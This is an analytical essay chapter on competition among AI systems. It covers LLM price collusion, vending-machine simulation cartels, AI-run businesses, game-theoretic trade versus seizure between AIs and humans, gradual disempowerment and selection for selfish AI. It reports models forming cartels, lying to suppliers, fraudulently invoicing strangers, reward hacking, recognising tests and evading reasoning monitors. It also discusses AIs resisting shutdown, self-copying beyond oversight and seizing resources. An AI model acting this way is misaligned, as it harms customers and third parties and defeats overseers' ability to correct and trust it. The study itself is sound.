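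The models still competed with each other in collusive markets. Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept the market price up, but it earned the least of the three collusive models because the others undercut it by a few cents. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, but DeepSeek sellers colluded poorly when they faced only each other. If more profitable models became more common, DeepSeek's spread could therefore undermine the high prices its profits depended on.

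Collusion also requires keeping newcomers out. Lee fixed the number of sellers at four, and at the competitive price each would earn about 0.08 per period. With 100 competitive sellers, each would earn about 0.0025 under the same demand formula. A cartel that earns 0.20 per seller would attract entrants as long as anyone could copy a pricing agent and launch a product. In an economy of freely copied AI workers, a cartel would last only if its members controlled something entrants could not easily get, such as chips or licences.

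Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market without exchanging messages, each specialising in certain products. Lee reports that in later tests of this kind, instructing the agents not to collude made no difference, while outside enforcement reduced collusion.

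When agents can exchange messages, collusion becomes open. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested used the messages to agree on price floors, and some took turns making the profitable trades.

### The vending-machine tests

Andon Labs has tested newer models in a richer setting. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model has one simulated year and $500 to build up a vending-machine business, dealing with suppliers and customers. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared the three models alone and in competition, with six solo runs per model and four Arena games.

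| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every model earned less when competing against two rivals, but still far more than it cost to run. GPT-6 Sol cost $104 in fees for a simulated year and made more than 130 times that amount when it ran alone. By Hanson's reasoning, new machines should keep entering until income falls to running cost, but the Arena does not have free entry.

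Models have varied sharply in their willingness to form cartels. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals and bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Claude Opus 5 then joined or proposed a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and declined each time, though it still lied to suppliers about the prices that others had offered.

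Cartels can also fail because a member breaks the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a summer test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that training strongly affects whether a model colludes, so the behaviour of one generation is a poor guide to that of the next.

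### Markets that work badly without collusion

High prices do not always mean that sellers are colluding. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a classic 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyer agents and 11 seller agents. Each agent knew only its own price limit. In theory the market should settle on six trades a round at $2.00, and Smith's human traders came close within five rounds. Markets run by the models did so less reliably, over ten runs each:

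| Traders | Spread of prices around $2.00, round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (Smith) | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 72% |

The larger GPT model often changed its offers one cent at a time and ended the round without a deal. These agents did not reliably reach the competitive price even in an open auction, so a price above it is weaker evidence of collusion than it would be among human traders.

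Competition can also reward speed over quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 agents for restaurants or contractors. When the system showed each customer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for consumers. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three worsened the outcome by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product.

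Sellers may also gain by misleading buyers. *Toolflation* (2026) set up a market in real software tools, where seller agents running on five commercial models wrote the listings and buyer agents saw only those listings. The sellers had neutral instructions, but competition led them to distort their listings. Because the tools returned different results, a buyer that believed a false claim could fail to get its question answered.

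### Firms run by AI agents

Trials with real money have gone much worse than the simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received a computer, $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing, and running them cost around $2,800. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

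On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a more controlled version, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five firms with $1,000 per firm. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every firm had a bank account, a way to take payments and a website, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Its firms sold nothing and lost an average of $89 each, compared with $203 for Claude's and $256 for Gemini's. The 15 firms took in $826 in total, according to GSMinfo's *ИИ-модели от OpenAI, Anthropic и Google запустили 15 бизнесов*. Permission to act was a constraint here too, since Microsoft blocked Claude's advertising account for lack of verification documents.

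Even though copying is free, nobody has a reason to add copies that lose money, so firms like these will not fill the economy yet. But the firms had run for only 77 hours, and many human founders would also be losing money after three days. Andon Labs pointed out that five firms per model are too few to rank the models. In the simulations, differences in skill may hide much of the effect of competition, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* puts a strong human strategy at about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the best model's result.

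The larger difference between these tests and an autonomous AI economy is ownership. In the pricing and vending tests, people choose the agent's goal, and an agent that does well cannot spend its profits on more copies of itself. The tests are therefore good evidence of how models behave when they work for human owners, but they don't show how AI systems would behave if they owned their hardware and had to earn enough to keep running.

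*AI Agent Economics* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Each of its simulated worlds starts with six identical agents with 38 units of energy each. An agent uses 3 units a day to stay alive and 0.08 for each call to its model, and only work that passes an automatic check creates new energy. An agent with no income runs out by day 13 of a 25-day run unless another agent gives it some. The agents can compete for work, trade, vote and stand for office. But they have little more than the energy they need to keep running because the rules make energy scarce, not because a growing number of copies has driven down their incomes, so the central step in Hanson's argument remains untested.

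## Human economies as competitors of AI

The agents in that simulation had only one another to trade with. Actual AI systems will start in a world where people own nearly all the land, power stations, chip factories and money. An AI that wants these things can earn them from people, outbid people for them or take them by force. The best option for the AI depends partly on what people can still offer in return.

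### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Suppose an AI can complete 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can complete 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two designs for each repair, while the person gives up only half a design. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs because they give up less to do each one.

If a person and an AI swap one repair for one design, both gain. The person can do two repairs in an hour and trade them for two designs, whereas an hour of design work would have produced only one. The AI gives up two designs, but in the time it would have needed to do the repairs itself, it can make four.

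Now suppose that anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like at $10 each. The two repairs a person does in an hour take the AI a twenty-fifth of an hour, which costs $0.40, so no customer will pay the person more than $0.40 an hour. The person still gains from trade, because a design now costs $0.10 and an hour's wage buys four, more than in the barter example. But eight hours of repairs bring in $3.20, and the worker can't live on that if a day's food and shelter cost $20.

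Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would by working alone with what they have. People could fall back on growing their own food only if they had land. AI firms that bid for land and electricity would also raise the cost of living.

The ceiling on the hourly wage in this example is a twenty-fifth of the price of an AI hour. Free copying of AI workers pushes that price down towards running cost. If scarce computing power raises the price to $1,000, the ceiling rises to $40. A wage of $20 is possible as long as an AI hour costs at least $500. If the AI then learns to do 500 repairs an hour, the same wage requires a price of at least $5,000.

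Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that it also matters which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to stay alive, so an AI that is short of chips has a reason to hire people and save its chips for more valuable work. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve, if it can do every job with less energy than a human worker. Salib and Goldstein think a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. However, the two kinds of scarcity are hard to separate, because every additional chip needs electricity to run.

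Low wages matter less to people who own assets. Someone with $500,000 invested at 5% receives $25,000 a year whatever the wage for repairs, and owners of chips or land gain when shortages raise their prices. People who live entirely on wages would need support from taxes or gifts.

### Evidence from paid work in 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model.

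The rise is very fast, but a client whose agent fails on some projects still needs someone to find out which ones. The index also covers only work a freelancer can deliver online, so it provides little evidence about jobs like the repairs in the example.

The work that people still do can also hold back output. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity far more than their software releases.

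A calculation with made-up numbers shows how that can happen. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest takes as long as before, making coding 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. People who do the rest of the work, such as testing or deciding what to build, then become more valuable, because more code now depends on each hour of their work.

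Today's healthy wages may not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a possible future in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for humans. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is roughly right, healthy wages in 2026 are weak evidence about wages after AI can also do the testing and the deciding.

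### Losing wealth and losing share

AI could outcompete people in either of Bostrom's two senses. People could lose their resources, or they could keep them while their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

Suppose people own 99% of the world economy and AI systems own the rest. If people's holdings grow by 3% a year and AI systems' holdings grow by 30%, then after about 40 years people own 1% of the economy but are more than three times as rich as when they started. Bostrom allowed for something like this when he wrote that property-owning robots without consciousness could in theory benefit everyone else by adding more to the total than they took as their share.

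But a small share may be hard to keep. Bostrom expected property rights to be imperfectly enforced, and thought very powerful competitors might take what others owned, in a coup or by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. A group with 1% of the world's wealth can pay for less defence and lobbying than a group with half of it, so a group whose share shrinks could end up losing the resources it still has.

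The weaker side might not lose everything in a fight, because it would probably have allies. Bostrom expected shifting alliances that cut across the two types. If advanced minds could permanently commit to an alliance, some of the weaker agents might join the winning side early and have their safety guaranteed from then on. Neither people nor AI systems can make such commitments yet.

### Trade or seizure

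Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to ask when an AI would do better to trade with people than to attack them. Under current law an AI system is property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. They give this situation the following illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
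|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have got if neither had attacked.

A law against switching AI systems off would not reliably solve the problem, because it only transfers value from people to the AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people would have to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A transfer can meet both conditions if a lone attacker wins 5,000, but not if it wins only 3,999.

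Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

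That result depends on how much each side values the future. The model leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and a footnote says that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is true only at very low discount rates. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3,000, and an attack is worth more. The limit is 0.06% per round, which is about 20% a year if the parties make one deal a day. If they make one a year, they have to be extremely patient. A constant risk that the other side will attack has the same effect as discounting, while gains that grew over time would have the opposite effect.

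Conflict can be a stable outcome even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help here too, by signalling that people intend to go on trading.

War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to settle. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side had an even chance of winning. Each would get 40% on average by fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 95% instead, it would get 76% on average from war and people would get 4%. Both sides could still gain from a settlement, but it may leave people with only slightly more than 4%.

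*The case for AI property rights* gives a reason why AIs might leave human property alone even when they could easily take it. If seizure became normal, every owner, including the AIs, would have to fear being next. But owners may be able to tell which group is at risk, which weakens the argument. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Lenders could not recover money from imprisoned merchants, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders. The Inquisition continued despite this harm to the country's economy.

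Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect people from an AI that could win a war with almost no harm to itself and had no use for human work. To keep war harmful to AIs, they suggest that people might prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. They would also deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight.

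The rights that make trade possible would also let AIs accumulate wealth. When a reader of the online post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, one of the authors replied that it would depend on whether people kept an advantage in producing something. The author also mentioned cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards work that is slow to become more productive. People might therefore go on earning an income, but their share of all property could keep falling, because the AIs could save more and invest at higher returns.

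### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

People might also lose influence without any AI attacking them or even seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people mainly because they depend on them. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does the work, generates most of the tax revenue and runs the security forces, a government loses much of its reason to care what its citizens want. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

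The argument applies to both of Bostrom's senses of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one often moves the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it makes up for their lost wages, but they then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that profit on persuading the public and the government to let them replace more people.

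Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economic argument overlooks ownership. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, free copying may push those wages down towards the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax more than half of the rest. He saw no competitive pressure to let AIs own capital, since an owner can let an AI invest without oversight and still keep the returns.

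Davidson therefore expected wealth and power to concentrate among a few people, but not to pass entirely out of human control. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that humans could lose power, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Most people own little capital and hold no high office, so the distinction may matter little to them.

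Today's owners also might not keep their position for long. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares people living peacefully beside more productive AIs to the landed aristocracy, who lived on rents while others did the work. But *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that industrialists soon overtook the landowners, because factories earned higher returns than land and could expand much further. Advanced AI might create new kinds of capital in the same way.

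Davidson answers that people could have AIs invest in the new kinds of capital for them. That would keep their returns up, but they would also have to spend little. If capital returns 30% a year and some owners reinvest all of it, an owner who reinvests 27 points and spends the other 3 will lose half their share relative to those owners in about 30 years. The thriftier owners could be other people, or AIs if the law let them own property.

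Legal ownership can also become a formality. British tax collectors still act in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends the money. However, English kings lost much of that power through civil war and revolution, so the comparison only partly supports the idea that owners could lose control gradually and without resisting.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects mainly to the lack of resistance in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Conflict over AI could therefore begin well before AI can do most jobs. Early resistance would also have the best chance of working,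 because a strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer still needs the workers.

Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment with a scenario in which AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. About 20 leading companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and whoever hands more control to AI gains an advantage. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over control, such as the view that an AI's own projects are as good a use of resources as any. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies, so their part of the economy shrinks. The scenario avoids Davidson's objection that leaders could strike a deal, because there are many competitors and no small group could stop the process by agreement.

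### Whether one AI-led economy could outgrow the rest

An economy led by AI might also come to dominate the world without taking anything from anyone. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes this as an economic route to a decisive strategic advantage. As with rival AI projects, the leader pulls further ahead only while the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson concludes that if this lasts long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

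A country that produces a quarter of world output has to grow 297-fold relative to everyone else to reach 99%, which is a little over eight doublings. If the others follow the same path one year behind, the leader has to fit those doublings into a single year, so it must double every six weeks on average. A country that starts with 0.5% of world output needs more than fourteen doublings, so it must double in less than four weeks on average. By comparison, an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double once.

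Software might improve that quickly, but mines, factories and power stations would have to keep pace. If land or materials limited the leader's growth, the countries behind it could catch up, unless the leader had already claimed the resources they needed.

The leader would have to try hard to stay ahead because ordinary trade also helps its rivals. Selling AI services abroad earns money but helps the buyers grow, and foreign firms can copy the products that AI helps to design. The leader would have to limit what it sold or charge enough to keep most of the gains. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that leaks would matter much less than they do now, because once AIs held all the sensitive knowledge, no human employee could pass it to a spy. The reader also thought that even a small country with a lead of months or years could outgrow the world, provided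 that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

Forethought sets aside military intervention, which is where other human economies have the most power over the leader. A fast-growing economy also needs minerals, machinery and chip-making equipment, and would probably have to buy some of them abroad. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell before the leader learned to make substitutes. They would have to act together, because each could profit greatly by selling while the others held out.

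## What competition selects for in AI systems

Competition can change what AI systems are like, as well as who gets chips, customers and land. When a model wins customers, its developer runs more copies of it and rivals imitate it, so whatever made it win becomes more common. This trait could be a habit, such as deceiving people when it is advantageous, or a final goal, which an AI pursues for its own sake. Researchers can already measure habits in current models, but the debate about final goals is still mostly theoretical.

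### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential future AIs will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, leave more descendants by killing cubs fathered by other males, but they don't need to be thinking about descendants to do this.

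Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The well-known exceptions are that animals help relatives who carry the same genes and others who will return the favour. He doubted that either exception would protect people. An AI's closest relatives are other AIs, so selection for helping relatives could produce AIs that help one another at our expense. An AI that is better than people at everything also has little to gain from their favours.

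The second premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. AI systems meet Lewontin's three requirements, because they differ, successors resemble their predecessors, and some spread faster than others. Hendrycks expected selection to be strong if there are many varied AIs, if they change quickly, and if companies or countries compete intensely. He also thought unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

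In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the options the first has and a few more, so its best option is never worse, and it should do at least as well. Other companies then copy it.

But this is true only if everyone else treats the two AIs alike. If banks and customers can tell which AI would cheat them, they may deal only with the other one, and its stricter rule then earns it money.

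The argument is also persuasive partly because it defines selfishness broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is selfish in this sense, even if its users get what they asked for. A definition this broad makes it easy to show that the market favours selfish AIs, but it doesn't follow that the market favours AIs that lie or resist being switched off. Hendrycks gave separate reasons to expect those traits. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and companies are less likely to remove an AI if doing so would disrupt their work.

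### Breeders and buyers

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's requirements for evolution by natural selection but point out that dogs meet them too. People killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Selection favours whatever the selector rewards, and in AI the selectors are people. Companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not arise from uncontrolled competition among copies of GPT-4.

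Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from natural selection in other ways. Engineers can make large changes on purpose, whereas evolution mostly works through small random ones. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lineages of AI systems and weakens selection on any one of them. But borrowing can also help a harmful trait spread. If deceptive advertising agents made more money, other companies could copy the technique within weeks, without waiting for the original agent to displace theirs.

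Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that a developer who removes selfish traits may end up with a less competitive AI, and that someone else can still build a selfish one. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation has become much safer while airlines compete for passengers. Airlines that neglect safety risk their reputation and even their survival. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

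In aviation, customers are on board when something goes wrong, so they have good reason to pay for safety. An AI's dishonesty doesn't always harm the buyer. Buyers will want to replace an AI that pretends to have finished its work, but one that lies to their suppliers may save them money. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in the vending-machine tests, even though it refused to join cartels. Buyers alone can't be relied on to select against this kind of lying, so the liability laws and regulations that Boudry and Friederich mention are especially important.

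Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Regulators also have no short list of known failures to check for in AI, as they do for nuclear reactors. AI's inner workings are obscure too, but Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders shaped animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

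### What buyers can measure

Current models differ enough to give buyers a real choice. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which suggests that a model's tendency to cheat depends partly on its developer.

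A buyer who wants a safe model also has to decide which kind of safety matters most. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a test in which attackers hide malicious instructions in the material an AI reads. Two Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, though another Google model had the worst cheating rate. Attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 64.7% of the time.

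There is no evidence yet that buyers are choosing models on these figures. The tracker is only days old, and before it most public data on safety came from developers' own tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Buyers may not notice the problem without this kind of data. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people whose agents got them worse deals didn't seem to realise it.

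Earnings also don't reliably steer buyers towards honest models. Grok 4.7 cheats about twelve times as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. In the vending-machine simulation, Grok earned 14% more than Claude when each model ran alone, but 2% less when they competed. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether cheating raises earnings. But it suggests that a buyer who looked only at profits could choose either one.

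Even low rates of cheating can matter. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that agents get many chances to cheat each day and that the rate to aim for is very close to zero. With 20 chances a day and the cheating rates found in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about one day in seven and Claude Opus 5.5 on more than half of days. The actual figures could be lower, because real opportunities may be less tempting than the ones testers design.

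### Selection for passing inspections

If people select against dishonest AI, they may also select for AI whose dishonesty they can't see. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the argument is circular. They also think a gradual build-up of deception would have to continue over many generations without the designers noticing and responding.

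The first reply is weaker than the second, because an AI can learn to cheat on a test without wanting to protect itself. In the report that TechRadar quotes, Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat during training, because passing a check earns the reward even when the model has skipped the work. Developers may then keep the cheating version because it scored well. This requires only that some forms of cheating are harder to catch than others.

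Suppose AIs that break rules spread 5% faster in each release cycle than AIs that follow them. Rule-breakers will become rarer relative to rule-followers if developers catch and withdraw more than 4.8% of them in each cycle. But this may not hold if some rule-breakers are harder to catch than others. Suppose there are two equally common kinds, and developers catch 10% of one and 1% of the other in each cycle. The average starts at 5.5%, above the threshold, and the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-followers falls for four cycles. It then rises, returning to its starting level after eight cycles and reaching three and a half times that level after 50. By then, almost all the rule-breakers are of the kind that is hard to catch.

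Inspectors could avoid this by improving their tests faster than the hidden kind spreads, but there are signs that this is getting harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The same model has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test. That rate may well be genuine, but a buyer has less reason to trust any test score when the model can recognise a test.

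### AIs that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such systems could "go feral", as domestic animals do when people no longer control their breeding. If the copies varied, selection over many generations would favour AIs that seek power and resist being switched off. Most computer viruses, by contrast, spread on their own but hardly evolve, because every copy is the same.

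They doubt that highly intelligent AIs would put up with this for long, since such AIs could plan their own development instead. That is plausible for one AI acting alone, but in a population of rivals, each AI can plan only its own successors. Unless the AIs can agree on limits, those whose plans lead to faster growth will become more common, even though nobody chose that result.

EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes a way to study how far such a problem could spread. It treats the work of building future AI as two competing pools, one cooperative and one uncooperative. Each pool can propagate itself, and cooperative development sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident.

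Suppose, in a very simple model, that the pool of cooperative AI systems grows by 10% a year and 1% of it turns uncooperative each year. If the uncooperative pool grows by only 5% a year on its own, perhaps because people keep shutting parts of it down, it never exceeds 20% of the total. If it grows by 12%, it makes up half of the total after 51 years, and its share keeps growing. Occasional escapes are tolerable only if escaped systems spread more slowly than supervised ones.

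### Copying the most competitive strategy

Competition selects for final goals differently than it selects for habits, because an agent can put off acting on a goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, even a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip. We could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without any special difficulty, so being good at making them doesn't depend on caring about them.

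Hendrycks thought that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals with more sensible aims. But an AI that thinks far ahead can wait to make paperclips. It can earn money, buy chips and do research just as the most successful AI does, then turn everything into paperclips once it is safe from rivals. If every agent is this patient, they all behave alike during the competition, so selection can't favour some goals over others.

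In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied similar reasoning to people and AI. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a matching one and gain similar influence. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

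Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in arguments about AI safety, and listed ways it could fail. For example, people may care less about the distant future than an AI does. If two groups start out equal, and one invests everything while the other spends half on present comforts, the second group begins with a third of all investments and keeps that share as long as both then grow at the same rate. Christiano therefore saw this as a one-time loss. Wei Dai, who debated the assumption with him, replied that a one-time loss could still mean we lose much of the universe's potential value.

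Dai also argued that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that defers to its user will defer to the user's mistakes too, and so lose ground to one that doesn't. Christiano answered that the user can give a broad instruction, such as to gain influence the user can later use for any purpose, and leave the details to the AI. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed sensible at the time.

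These objections are weaker when all the competitors are AIs. Two systems of similar ability can probably understand each other's strategies, and neither has to wait for a person to approve its plans. So patience could protect an AI's strange goals better than it protects human goals.

### The cost of loyal successors

Some competitive strategies are harder for agents that care about specific goals. An advanced AI will probably compete by building better AIs, and each new design could have different goals. An AI that cares about paperclips has to check that its successor does too. An AI that would accept any capable successor can skip this check and build the next version sooner. Similarly, some parents want their children to succeed at whatever they choose, while others want them to carry on the family business.

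In this example, two AIs start with equal resources, and each would double them with every generation of successors. The careful AI spends time on checks, so it ends each generation with 2% less, but all its descendants keep its goal. The careless AI makes no checks, and in each generation 5% of its descendants that still have the original goal acquire a new one. The table shows the share of resources held by AIs with each goal.

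| | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The careful AI's goal | 45% | 12% |
| The careless AI's original goal | 33% | 0.5% |
| New goals among the careless AI's descendants | 22% | 88% |

The careless AI's descendants end up with most of the resources, but its original goal almost disappears. The careful AI loses ground overall, but its goal does far better. Competition in this example favours not caring what successors want, rather than any particular final goal. If only 1% of descendants changed their goals in each generation, the careless AI's original goal would outgrow the careful AI's, so too much checking can harm the goal it is meant to protect.

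The disadvantage of careful checking depends heavily on the number of redesigns, and over ten generations it is small. An AI could also stop redesigning its mind once further improvements became small and make exact copies, which need much less checking. Selection for carelessness is therefore likely to be strongest when new kinds of AI design, or new resources, keep giving an advantage to whoever moves first.

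### Whether selection favours wanting intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favours AIs that want more intelligence for its own sake. It accepts that a highly intelligent AI could have making paperclips as its goal, but rejects the assumption that such a goal would typically survive training, self-improvement and competition. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who argues that drives such as self-preservation and gaining resources start as means to other ends and become ends themselves. AIs shaped by this competition need not be kind to people, and the essay does not claim they would be.

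Its main argument is that a narrow goal takes effort to maintain. An AI devoted to making paperclips, for example, must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must also reject changes to its mind that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. An AI that simply wants to become more intelligent avoids both problems.

Carrying a goal does slow an AI's copying, but the effect has to be fairly large to matter during growth, because even a tiny self-copying machine would run out of atoms within 300 doublings. For a goal to fall from half of a growing population to 1% in that time, its carriers have to make about 1.5% fewer copies than the rest at every doubling. Keeping a definition of "paperclip" up to date might reduce copying by much less than that. A smaller disadvantage could still add up after growth ended, if AIs went on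 dying and replacing one another.

Wanting intelligence for its own sake can also be a competitive disadvantage. At some point, building another laboratory brings in less than spending the same money on power stations or defence. An AI that values intelligence only as a means will stop building laboratories at that point, whereas one that values it for its own sake may continue. The second AI could hold back in order to have more intelligence later, but then it too is copying a strategy that its goal doesn't directly favour.

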